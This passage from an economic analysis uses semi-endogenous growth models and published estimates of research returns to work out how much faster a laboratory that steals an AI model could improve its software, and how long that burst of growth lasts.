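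In Le Van and colleagues' model, the return is not always smooth, because the economy can overshoot if existing knowledge makes new discoveries much harder and knowledge also becomes obsolete. Too much knowledge nearly halts research, obsolescence then shrinks the stock of knowledge, discoveries become easy again, and the cycle repeats. They describe the parameter values behind their more complex cycles as a stress test of the theory, not an estimate. The idea production function used here has no obsolescence and no delay between a discovery and its effect on later research, so the thief's growth falls steadily and never drops below the old rate.

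Growth can also oscillate when companies choose their research effort. Arnold (2006), in *The Dynamics of the Jones R&D Growth Model*, worked out the transition in the full version of Jones's 1995 model, where research effort responds to market incentives. With constant returns to research labor (a λ of 1), exactly one path leads to balanced growth, and growth along that path can either approach its long-run rate steadily or oscillate around it. The thief's smooth decline therefore depends partly on the assumption that research labor follows a fixed schedule.

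Atkeson, Burstein and Chatzikonstantinou (2018), in *Transitional Dynamics in Aggregate Models of Innovative Investment*, calculated the effect of a subsidy that permanently raises research labor in the US economy by 10 percent. In the version of their model closest to Jones's, β is 2.67 and λ is 1, so m^r gives a long-run productivity gain of just under 4 percent. In their calculation, productivity is 2.9 percent above its old trend after 20 years and 3.7 percent above after 100.

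That calculation assumes that new firms only add products to the economy. If they also take over products from existing firms, as in another version, the gain after 20 years is 1.7 percent, but after 100 years it is still 3.5 percent. The long-run multiple thus holds up well, while the speed of the transition is much less certain. Half of the long-run gain arrives in about 9 years in one version and 24 in the other. (Atkeson and colleagues list these half-lives as 110 and 287 years, but the numbers match their own productivity figures only if the unit is months.)

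In their main results, they assume that research labor jumps all at once, as it would after a theft. When they instead let companies choose how quickly to move people into research, productivity after 20 and 100 years was about the same. Output rises by less than productivity, though, because the additional researchers have to leave other jobs. A thief avoids most of that loss because its new researchers come from outside its workforce, and it gives up only whatever else its chips could have been doing.

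Atkeson and colleagues use a linear approximation, which is accurate for a 10 percent change but not for a theft that multiplies research labor by ten. In the tenfold example, the approximation gives the correct long-run multiple but leaves out much of the early burst. It would put initial growth at 2.15 times the old rate instead of 3.16, and the idea stock after one year at 2.6 times the no-theft level instead of 3.7.

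For a single laboratory, the more important choice may be how many people to employ once it has the stolen model. If the laboratory with 100 researchers gains the equivalent of 200 more and lets 50 of its own people go, m is 2.5 instead of 3, and its long-run lead with n at 20 percent falls from 5.5 years to 4.6. The laboratory could instead hire more people, if skilled staff become more valuable with so much AI labor to direct. The formulas apply in either case, provided that m counts the thief's research labor after these changes.

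## How the fishing-out parameter sets the size and length of the burst

If λ stays the same, a lower β, meaning that ideas get harder to find more slowly, gives the thief a larger long-run gain in its idea stock. Whether it also makes the burst last longer, or puts the thief further ahead in years, depends on what else changes with β. On a balanced growth path λ · n = β · g, where g is the growth rate of A, so changing β requires changing at least one of λ, n and g.

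### Two ways of changing β

In the tenfold theft example with λ at 0.5, one option is to hold n fixed, so that the thief's research labor triples every year. How fast its software would grow without the theft then depends on β. Each year the idea stock would grow ninefold if β is 0.25, threefold if β is 0.5, and by a factor of 1.7 if β is 1. The long-run multiple, m^r, is 100, 10, and 3.2 respectively. The burst fades at the rate λ · n, which is the same for all three values of β, so in every case excess growth halves after six months. The time lead is also 2.1 years for all three.

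The other option is to hold g fixed, so that the software triples every year whatever β is. β then determines how fast research labor must have been growing. Tripling every year takes a ninefold yearly increase in research labor if β is 1, but only a 1.7-fold increase if β is 0.25. Slower growth in research labor makes the burst last longer, because new research takes longer to outweigh the earlier research. It also lengthens the lead, which is ln(m)/n.

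| β | Long-run multiple of the idea stock | Excess growth halves after (n fixed) | Long-run lead (n fixed) | Excess growth halves after (g fixed) | Long-run lead (g fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 0.50 years | 2.1 years | 1.00 years | 4.2 years |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 years | 2.1 years | 0.50 years | 2.1 years |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.50 years | 2.1 years | 0.25 years | 1.05 years |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.50 years | 2.1 years | 0.13 years | 0.52 years |

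Holding n fixed makes sense when comparing two fields of research. Suppose a thief can use the stolen model for research on training methods or chip design, and has been expanding both teams at the same rate. The field with the lower β will improve more, but in either field the thief will end up the same number of years ahead of its old schedule.

Holding g fixed makes sense for an outsider who has watched one laboratory's software improve but does not know β. This is the more common situation, because outsiders can infer something about a company's rate of progress from its published models, while the company can more easily hide its staff numbers and the work its chips do. Uncertainty about β then makes the lead uncertain too. If β could be anywhere between 0.25 and 1, a tenfold theft could give a lead of one to four years.

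Jones also held the long-run growth rate fixed when calculating how long an economy takes to settle after a change in research. Suppose the idea stock grows at 1 percent a year in the long run and something pushes growth up to 2 percent. Half of the excess is gone after 14 years if β is 3, after 41 years if β is 1, and after 203 years if β is 0.2. These times are inversely proportional to the long-run growth rate. If the growth rate doubled at a laboratory whose software normally triples every year, half of the excess would be gone in about six weeks if β were 3 and in 22 months if β were 0.2.

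Atkeson and colleagues use another method to keep g the same while β changes. They add a stock of freely available scientific progress that makes researchers more productive, and adjust its growth rate until the economy grows at the desired pace. For a thief, this would mean that published research from elsewhere accounts for part of its software's growth. The lead and the half-life in the last two columns stay the same, because both depend on β · g and not on the source of the growth.

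If the laboratory is on its balanced growth path and relies on its own research, g/n equals r, so an observer who knows both g and n can calculate the long-run multiple and the long-run lead. In the example g and n are both ln 3, so r is 1, the multiple is 10 and the lead is 2.1 years. λ must then equal β, and their shared value affects only the timing. With both at 1, growth jumps to ten times the old rate, and the excess over that rate halves in a month. With both at 0.25, growth rises by only 78 percent at first, and the excess takes 1.6 years to halve.

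### Measuring the idea stock on a different scale

The value of β depends on how one measures A. Suppose a second measure, B, equals A raised to the power k. The growth rate of B is k times that of A, and substituting B for A in the idea production function gives

growth rate of B = k · δ · L^λ / B^(β/k)

The equation has the same form as before, but the fishing-out parameter is now β/k.

For example, Jones measures progress in chips by the number of transistors on a chip and gets a β of about 0.2. Counting the transistors along one edge instead gives the square root of that number, so k is one half and β doubles to about 0.4. Ideas would then seem to be getting harder to find twice as fast, though the research hasn't changed. A theft that eventually multiplied the transistors on a chip by 100 would multiply those along an edge by 10.

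The time lead would be the same on both scales, because a chip reaches a million transistors on the same day that it reaches a thousand along each edge. This holds for any scale that rises whenever A rises, including scales on which the idea production function no longer has a constant β. In Ord's chess example, researchers usually rate programs by Elo score, which is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. The same progress is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in strength. Summary scores of AI capability have the same ambiguity, and often nobody has argued that one scale is more natural than another.

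The multiple by which the idea stock grows therefore means little without its unit. A tenfold gain in training efficiency means the thief can train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, but a tenfold gain in capability has no clear meaning until someone defines a scale for it.

When β and g come from different sources, they must still describe the same measure. Raising that measure to a power k doesn't change their product, because it divides β by k and multiplies g by k. Jones's β of about 3 is for the productivity of the US economy. Combining it with the growth rate of software that triples every year would imply that a tenfold theft loses half its excess growth in a month, and there is no reason to believe that figure.

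A β of 1 is not a natural threshold either, since measuring a different power of A can move β from one side of 1 to the other. The same is true of an r of 1 if the thief's research labor does not depend on A. A β of 0 is a natural threshold, because dividing zero by k still gives zero. Whether proportional improvements get harder to find at all therefore does not depend on which power of A one measures.

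### When ideas do not get harder to find

After a one-time increase in research labor, the burst of growth fades whenever β is above 0, even if r is greater than 1. With β at 0.25 and λ at 0.5, r is 2 and the thief's stock of ideas eventually becomes a hundred times what it would otherwise have been. Growth still returns to its old rate, because each advance makes the next one harder. A high r makes the eventual gain larger, but it could keep growth accelerating only if the thief's discoveries also added to its research labor.

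If β is exactly 0, as in Romer's equation, the burst never ends. The theft then has a growth effect, multiplying the growth rate by m^λ for as long as the thief keeps the extra labor.

With g fixed, a β of 0 also means an n of 0, because a constant research force is enough to keep the software tripling every year. After a theft that multiplies research labor by ten, the software improves 32-fold every year. The thief's lead grows by about 2.2 years each year, without limit.

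If research labor keeps growing, the laboratory's growth rate rises every year even without the theft. The theft makes that rate 3.16 times as high at every date, so the ratio of the two idea stocks increases without limit. Despite this growth effect, the time lead levels off at ln(m)/n, or 2.1 years if research labor triples annually. Without the theft, the laboratory would have had ten times the labor 2.1 years later, and it would then have been growing just as fast.

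A very small β gives nearly the same results as zero for a time, and that time is shorter when the idea stock grows faster. Atkeson and colleagues use a β of 0.04 to represent Romer's kind of model because the two give similar results for the first century after a change. With that β, a λ of 0.5 and an idea stock growing at 1 percent a year, the excess growth from a tenfold rise in research labor would take almost 700 years to fall by half. In the laboratory whose software triples every year, it would take about six years.

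The next table gives the thief's idea stock as a multiple of what it would have been without the tenfold theft, with g again fixed at a tripling every year.

| β | After one month | After one year | After three years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 10.8 | 1,240 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 5.3 | 24 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

β hardly matters in the first month, because growth starts at 3.16 times the old rate in every row and the idea stock has not yet risen enough for fishing out to have much effect. After three years the answers range from 3 to over 1,000.

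Atkeson and colleagues find the same pattern in the US economy. Uncertainty about β has little effect on their results over 20 years, but a large effect on the long-run benefits of supporting research. Using a similar model, Atkeson and Burstein (2019), in *Aggregate Implications of Innovation Policy*, found that reasonably sized subsidies could raise productivity only modestly over 20 years but might still produce substantial welfare gains. For an AI laboratory, β can be ignored for a much shorter time, because the example laboratory makes about as much progress in ten weeks as an economy advancing at 1 percent a year makes in 20 years.

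### The case for fully endogenous growth

Research labor grew for decades while growth did not speed up, which is the evidence against Romer's equation. A β above 0 is one explanation. Young offered another in *Growth without Scale Effects* in 1998, and several economists soon developed similar models. A larger economy has more researchers, but it also has more kinds of product to improve. If the number of products grows in proportion to the population, the number of researchers per product stays the same, and so does the growth rate.

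These models are called Schumpeterian, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, or second-wave endogenous growth models. In the notation used here, with Q for the number of product lines, their equation is

growth rate of A = δ · (L/Q)^λ

This equation has no fishing-out effect. Growth stays constant if research effort per product line stays constant, and a lasting increase in that effort raises growth permanently.

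Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, made perhaps the strongest empirical case for this view. They pointed out that Jones's argument concerns the number of researchers, but a model with β above 0 can also be tested against the growth rate of that number. From the early 1950s to 2000, the growth rate of research labor fell by more than two thirds in the United States and in a group of five rich countries. If lasting productivity growth requires lasting growth in research labor, productivity growth should eventually have fallen too. It slowed until about 1975 but then picked up, and it had no clear trend over the half-century.

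Research spending fits the Schumpeterian account better. It stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of US output from 1957 to 2000, and growth was steady too. Ha and Howitt also fitted both theories to the early part of the data and used them to forecast the rest. Over twelve such tests, the semi-endogenous model's average forecast error was 8.51, nearly twice the Schumpeterian model's 4.35, because it kept predicting a slowdown that had not arrived by 2000.

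Some of Ha and Howitt's other results are less favorable. The two theories fit the whole period about equally well, and neither fit it much better than a straight line. The results also depend on how research is measured. Research spending was a roughly constant share of output, but the share of American workers doing research rose significantly, which should have raised growth in a Schumpeterian model. They acknowledge that the trends favor the semi-endogenous theory if military and space research is excluded, as it is in many studies of industrial productivity, although their forecasting test still does not favor it.

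They also considered that the whole half-century might have been a transition, too short to show the long-run relationship. They replied that the theory's long-run predictions would then be untestable with the available data and have little relevance to policy. That objection is fair for national economies but weaker for AI laboratories, where the effect of even a β of 0.25 would become visible within a few years.

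Data from after 2000 fit the semi-endogenous view better than earlier data do. Jones notes that productivity growth has been slower since around 2003. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Both changes are in the direction that a positive β would predict, though the slowdown may have other causes.

### The semi-endogenous reply

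The Schumpeterian result holds only if β is exactly 0 within each product line and the number of lines rises in exact proportion to the population. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, put both kinds of model into one framework and varied these two parameters. If lines multiply more slowly than people, research effort per line keeps rising and growth speeds up without end, which is the problem the models were supposed to solve. If lines multiply faster, effort per line falls toward zero. The remaining growth then comes only from new varieties, and its rate depends on population growth, as in a semi-endogenous model.

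Ha and Howitt tested a more general equation in which neither condition has to hold. Their estimates fell outside the range that semi-endogenous theory allows, but many were imprecise, and only about a third were at least two standard errors outside it. The economist Trammell writes in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that some later Schumpeterian models avoid the need for exact values but make another problem worse.

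The problem is that if growth depends on research effort per product line, an economy could grow faster by concentrating its researchers on fewer products. Trammell found that in almost every model of this kind, rapidly shrinking the range of products toward zero would produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time. Real economies could not move researchers that quickly, but the models imply that even a slower shift would be enormously valuable, and no country or company seems to have noticed. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently returning to the product variety of the early modern period would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold level effect. The paper concludes that the growing number of products is probably not the main reason why larger populations have not brought faster growth.

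A Schumpeterian can avoid this conclusion by assuming, as Young did, that extra researchers on any one product add very little. Trammell explains that progress in Young's model rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. The 2026 paper argues that such steeply diminishing returns are empirically questionable, and that assuming them comes close to assuming the result.

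Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb also looked at research on individual products, partly to test the claim that β is 0 within a product line, and found it above 0 almost everywhere. Trammell, who finds the semi-endogenous explanation more convincing, does not think this settles the matter. Aghion and colleagues (2025) point out that companies may abandon a product once it becomes too hard to improve and replace it with a new one that still has room for improvement. Improvements within each product line would then run out while the economy as a whole kept growing at a constant rate.

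Cross-country data also give the semi-endogenous view some support. Luintel and Pourpourides (2026), in *New results and a model of scale effects on growth*, compared 19 developed countries with 26 emerging ones. More research was associated with faster growth in the emerging countries but not in the developed ones. The paper explains this with a semi-endogenous model in which the amount of research affects growth during a transition but not near the balanced growth path. Like the emerging countries, a thief would be in a transition just after the theft. But without China and India, the estimated effect of research staff on income growth falls by more than two thirds and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

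### What each theory predicts for a thief

The thief's burst fades in a semi-endogenous model but lasts in Romer's model. In a Schumpeterian model, the outcome depends on what the thief does with the extra researchers.

Suppose a laboratory has ten research projects with 100 researchers each, and a theft gives it 9,000 more researchers. If it keeps the same ten projects, effort per project rises tenfold and growth is permanently higher, as in Romer's model. If it instead starts 90 new projects of the same size, it gains a wider range of products once, but each project advances no faster than before and the laboratory's growth rate does not change. In the economy-wide models, the number of products follows the population or the size of the market. A stolen model adds researchers without adding customers, so on the most direct reading, effort per product rises and the theft raises the growth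 rate.

Trammell describes two possibilities for the size of that effect when research is automated in a Schumpeterian world. If adding researchers to a single product brings sharply diminishing returns, there may be a limit to how fast any product can improve, however many researchers work on it. The thief's growth would then rise permanently, but perhaps by very little. Alternatively, competition may have wasted most research effort by making each company develop its own slightly different product. Automated researchers that coordinated well could then bring extremely fast growth by concentrating on a few products. Trammell considers this much less plausible. If it were true, a thief managing all its researchers together would be well placed to benefit, but so would any large laboratory today, even without a stolen model.

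A positive β is the safer assumption for a thief that wants to improve one kind of software. Even the critique by Aghion and colleagues allows that individual products can get harder to improve, and its argument relies on companies moving to new ones. The burst would fade while the thief kept working on the same technology. The thief could renew it only by finding a new approach with easier problems, which would itself take research.

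The theories would be easier to tell apart in an AI laboratory than in a national economy. If the laboratory whose software triples every year increased its research labor tenfold through theft, its software growth rate three years later would still be 3.16 times the old rate with β = 0, but only 1.43 times with β = 0.25 and 1.03 times with β = 1.

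## Estimates of how fast AI research gets harder

Most central estimates of r for AI software fall between 0.8 and 1.9. If a theft multiplies research labor by ten, a published estimate of r from the history of the whole US economy implies that the thief's software might eventually be twice as good as it would have been without the theft. The top of one published range for language models implies that it might eventually be more than a thousand times as good.

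### Estimating r without knowing β

Since r equals g/n on a balanced growth path, two growth rates are enough to estimate it. Splitting r into λ and β is harder, because every pair of values with the same ratio is consistent with the same steady growth.

The usual starting point is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. If the number of researchers rises and growth does not, productivity must have fallen. Doubling the density of computer chips, for instance, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Economists have argued over what such figures mean, but in a review for the OECD, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy found considerable consensus about what the data show.

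For the US economy between 1930 and 2015, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 3.1, assuming that λ is 1. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set λ at 0.75 to allow for duplication, which lowers the estimate of β to 2.4. Because λ and β fall by similar proportions, r only changes from 0.32 to 0.31. With either value of r, a tenfold increase in research labor eventually makes the idea stock about 2.1 times as large.

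MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take a 21.5-fold jump in research effort, followed by growth in that effort of 40 percent a year instead of the historical 4 percent. The jump would make progress ten times as fast at once, and the faster growth would sustain that pace. If research effort kept growing at 4 percent after the jump, as after a one-time theft, half of the extra speed would be gone in about three years.

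These figures describe technology as a whole. AI software has its own measures of progress, and its r appears to be several times higher.

### The estimates for AI software

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research input by the number of papers per year that OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, lists in each field. They measured output using existing estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given level of performance had fallen. They fitted the parameters with Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it according to how well each value fits the data. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the exponents across the three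 fields and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing power 3.7-fold. They weighted the two by their shares of research spending and assumed that algorithms became three times as efficient each year, which gives an r of about 0.96.

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar calculation with rounder numbers. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments all triple each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

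*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives the newest estimate, an r of 1.07. It combines four measures of efficiency, with half the weight on the falling cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and divides the combined rate by the growth of staff at leading laboratories. Chess programs have a longer record, with Elo ratings for every year instead of a single average trend. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimate r for chess at 0.83 in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods with case studies.

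The next table shows what each estimate implies for m^r, the long-run gain in the idea stock, after a tenfold increase in research labor. The intervals are 90 percent for Ho and Whitfill's fields and 95 percent for the others.

| Source | Field | r | Interval for r | Long-run multiple | Range of the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US economy, λ = 1 | 0.32 | – | 2.1 | – |
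| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology as a whole, λ = 0.75 | 0.31 | – | 2.1 | – |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 6.8 | 3.4–13 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 18 | 5–120 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | above 1 | 0.38–2.71 | above 10 | 2.4–510 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 78 | 12–1,600 |
| Chan and colleagues | Average of those three fields | 1.39 | – | 24 | – |
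| Cunningham and colleagues | AI algorithms | 1.00 | – | 10 | – |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | AI software, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 12 | 2.8–330 |

Because r is an exponent, moderately different values of r give very different multiples. The intervals also leave out any error in the model itself. The multiples are not fully comparable across fields, since each field measures its idea stock in its own unit.

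Much of the disagreement comes from differing views on how fast AI software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates besides the one they use. If research inputs triple each year, those estimates imply the following.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | r | Long-run multiple after a tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 | 2.3 |
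| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.83 | 6.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining, the figure they use | 1.00 | 10 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.14 | 14 |
| 10 times | All stages, a later estimate | 2.10 | 125 |

Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. The later stages, called post-training, have also brought large gains. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates of r leave out these gains, which lowers the estimates.

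### Progress that needed more chips

Computing power grew quickly in the years that these estimates cover, and some of the progress attributed to software depended on that growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* draws on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with the scale of training. The remaining changes contributed a factor of about 2.6, or 9 percent a year. If only these counted as software progress, r would be about 0.1, and a tenfold increase in research labor would eventually improve the software by 27 percent.

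Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, as an example of a change whose benefits depend on scale. It improves large training runs much more than small ones. They conclude that rising computing power biases estimates of r upward, and that r would be lower for a developer whose computing power was fixed or growing slowly. Their conclusion applies to a thief with few chips.

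Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's capability equals the computing power used to train it multiplied by the smaller of A and that computing power. A laboratory with 10 units of computing power then gains nothing by raising A above 10 until it gets more chips. But they also suggest a less discouraging explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. A laboratory that expected no more chips would have looked for different methods and might have found them.

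A second problem with computing power matters more for theft. AI research requires both labor and chips for experiments, and most estimates of r for AI measure what happens when both increase, whereas a stolen model increases only labor. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power makes up about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If each input contributes in proportion to its cost, one percent more labor raises total research input by only about a third of a percent. The r for labor alone is then about a third of the r for all inputs, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1.

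On this assumption, a tenfold increase in labor would raise total research input by a factor of 2.15, the cube root of ten. With an r of 1.39, the long-run multiple falls from 24 to 2.9, which is close to the figure for the US economy.

How much a thief loses this way depends on how well researchers can make up for missing chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips, which is 0 if research needs them in fixed proportions and rises as one can more easily replace the other. They got 2.58 when they counted all the computing power that companies use for research, which means that extra researchers can replace chips fairly easily.

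Cunningham and colleagues then assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. The relevant input is then research computing power divided by the computing power of one such run, multiplied by an allowance for what researchers can learn from smaller experiments. For example, if they could extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. Better algorithms do not increase this input, because they make experiments and full training runs more efficient in the same proportion. Under this assumption the elasticity was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from 0, and extra researchers without extra chips would add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems right because changing one assumption reverses the result.

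### Counting research and measuring progress

Paper counts are a rough substitute for research labor. They give more weight to productive researchers, who tend to publish more, but they miss people who train models without publishing. They can overstate or understate the growth of research labor, depending on whether the uncounted work grew slower or faster than the published work. Chan and colleagues describe Ho and Whitfill's measure as a count of authors, but Ho and Whitfill write that they counted papers.

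Research in one field also helps others. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip past a layer and owe much to computer vision research. Similarly, counting only OpenAI's staff leaves out the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Ho and Whitfill think research input has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, including academic work would lower the growth rate of inputs and raise r.

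The estimate of r can change a great deal depending on whose staff growth is used. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector has grown only about 23 percent a year. Dividing the same efficiency gains by the slower rate would put r above 4. However, that figure would be the return to expanding research across the whole sector, and a thief expands only its own research.

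The ratio of growth rates, g/n, also assumes a balanced growth path. The idea production function implies that the growth rate of A changes at the rate λ · n − β · g. If progress is speeding up, λ · n is larger than β · g, and g/n is smaller than the true r. Ho and Whitfill assumed constant progress but thought that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might have sped it up. If so, their OpenAI-based estimate is too low.

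Research inputs have also changed since then. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. Comparing this year's surge in inputs with an older rate of software progress would underestimate r, because software progress takes time to respond to added inputs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore compare the older rate with input growth from roughly the same years.

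Better software can reduce the computation needed to train a model or to run one, and r may differ between the two. Most estimates use training efficiency. Running efficiency matters more for forecasting how many AI researchers a laboratory can operate, while training efficiency matters more to a thief that wants to train better models. The two have recently improved at similar rates. In the data behind the October estimate, the computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance fell about 3.2-fold a year, and the computation needed to train one fell 2.7-fold. Dividing by the growth of laboratory staff gives an r of 1.36 for running and 1.15 for training. Using running efficiency in place of training efficiency therefore probably raises the estimate of r a little, although the running figure comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half.

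Market prices would be a poor substitute for either measure. The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, but part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, which shifts costs from running the model to training it. Treating the whole fall as software progress would greatly exaggerate r.

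### The trouble with a λ of 1.40

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but λ should be below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic and attribute it to their data, which they think are too limited to estimate each exponent separately. They had only one average rate of software progress for each field, and many combinations of λ and β fit a single rate about equally well. They do not propose the other conceivable explanation, that large teams can achieve things small ones cannot.

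The problem therefore does not necessarily bias r. If λ is really 1, the same ratio implies a β of about 0.72 instead of 1.01, and a theft that multiplies research labor by ten still gives a long-run multiple of 24. Reducing λ to 1 while keeping β at 1.01 would be a mistake, because it would cut r to 0.99 and the multiple to 9.8 without any change in the growth data.

The value of λ does affect the first few months after the theft. Suppose research labor was tripling every year and the theft multiplies it by ten.

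| λ | Growth multiple at once | Excess growth halves after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 6 months |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 2.4 months |
| 1 | 10 | 1 month |
| 1.40 | 25 | 9 days |

The bottom row almost certainly exaggerates how high the burst goes and how fast it fades. A λ between 0.5 and 1 is more plausible. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence from Jones and Williams that λ is above 0.5, and an argument by Ekerdt and Wu for a value closer to 1 when the researchers are AI. As a growing share of people go into research, researchers' average ability falls, and Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent duplication to this decline. Copies of one AI model are all equally able, so adding more of them would not lower the average.

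### Conclusions that do not depend on β

The burst fades as long as β is above 0, and the evidence that β is above 0 is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value. If β were 0 and λ were 1, a laboratory that tripled its research labor every year would triple its software's growth rate every year too. Software that improved threefold in one year would improve 27-fold the next year and almost 20,000-fold the year after. Even the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is a tenfold gain each year.

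When research inputs triple every year, increasing all of them tenfold gives the thief a 2.1-year lead, whatever β is. If the theft raises only labor, and labor accounts for a third of research input, the lead is about eight months. For a thief short of chips, labor's share of research input therefore affects the lead far more than β does.

An outsider who knows only that the software triples every year would estimate the lead as r · ln(m)/g. With the October interval for r, a tenfold increase in research input could be worth anywhere from 11 months to a little over five years.

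An analyst can also say how much worse one theft would be than another by the same thief without settling on an estimate of r. Because 100^r is the square of 10^r, for any r a hundredfold increase in research labor has twice the long-run effect of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, and it gives twice the lead in years.

The eventual quality of the thief's software is far less certain. Even the most recent estimate gives a multiple between 2.8 and 330, before any correction for missing chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that better measurements of efficiency progress would most reduce the uncertainty about whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. Those measurements would also narrow the range for r. To estimate the lead in years, an outsider would instead need to know how a laboratory divides its research spending among people, experiments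 and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI researchers.

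## How the thief's existing research base changes the gain

Even with those spending figures, an outsider could not work out a thief's lead without knowing H, the research labor the thief had before the theft. The step multiple m is 1 + S/H, so the same stolen workforce S multiplies a small laboratory's research far more than a large one's. The small laboratory may still finish behind the large one and far behind the victim.

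### Two thieves with the same stolen workforce

Suppose two laboratories steal the same model on the same day, and each has enough spare chips to add 900 researcher-equivalents. The small laboratory already has 100 and the large one 900. Research labor in both, including the labor added by the stolen model, triples every year, so n is ln 3.

| | Small laboratory | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
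| Research labor before the theft (H) | 100 | 900 |
| Research labor after the theft | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Step multiple (m) | 10 | 2 |
| Growth at once, as a multiple of the old rate (λ = 0.5) | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| Long-run lead over its own no-theft path | 2.1 years | 0.63 years |

Without the thefts, the small laboratory would always have been ln(9)/ln(3) = 2 years behind the large one. Afterwards, the large laboratory has only 1.8 times as much research labor, so the gap eventually shrinks to ln(1.8)/ln(3) years, or a little over six months. Most of the catching up happens early. With λ at 0.5, the gap is 1.1 years after one year and 0.7 years after three, measured on the schedule the large laboratory would have followed without its own theft.

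If both laboratories steal the model, the small one cannot overtake the large one, because both gain the same number of researcher-equivalents. This shrinks the ratio between them but leaves the large laboratory with more. If only the small laboratory stole the model, it would have 1,000 researcher-equivalents against the large one's 900 and would eventually pull ahead by about five weeks.

### Proportional gain, level and distance to a rival

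The table's tenfold figure compares the small laboratory only with its own no-theft path, so it doesn't show that the laboratory becomes the leader. If r is 1, the small laboratory's idea stock eventually becomes ten times what it would have been, while the large laboratory's doubles. But the large laboratory started with nine times the idea stock, so it still ends up with 1.8 times as much as the small one.

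The small laboratory gets 2.1 years ahead of its old path, but the large one moves ahead by 0.63 years in the meantime, so the gap between them closes by about 1.5 years.

Comparing the two laboratories by the absolute amount each adds to its idea stock is less useful than comparing them in years, partly because r determines which one adds more. The unit here is the small laboratory's stock without the theft. If r is 1, the small laboratory's stock rises from 1 to 10 and the large laboratory's from 9 to 18, so both add 9. If r is 1.39, the average that Chan and colleagues calculated, the small laboratory adds about 24 and the large one about 34. If r is one third, the small laboratory adds more than twice as much as the large one.

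### The gap to the victim

The victim keeps its model and usually has more chips to run it on. If both sides' research labor grows at the same rate, the long-run gap between them is

ln(L_victim / L_thief) / n

In this formula, the thief's labor is H before the theft and m · H afterwards, so the theft closes a share ln(m) / ln(L_victim / H) of the gap.

In this example, the victim has 1,000 researcher-equivalents of its own and gets 9,000 more from the model. The next table shows the long-run gap for each thief and, in brackets, the share of that gap the theft closes.

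| Copies the thief runs, compared with the victim | S | Small laboratory (H = 100) | Large laboratory (H = 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
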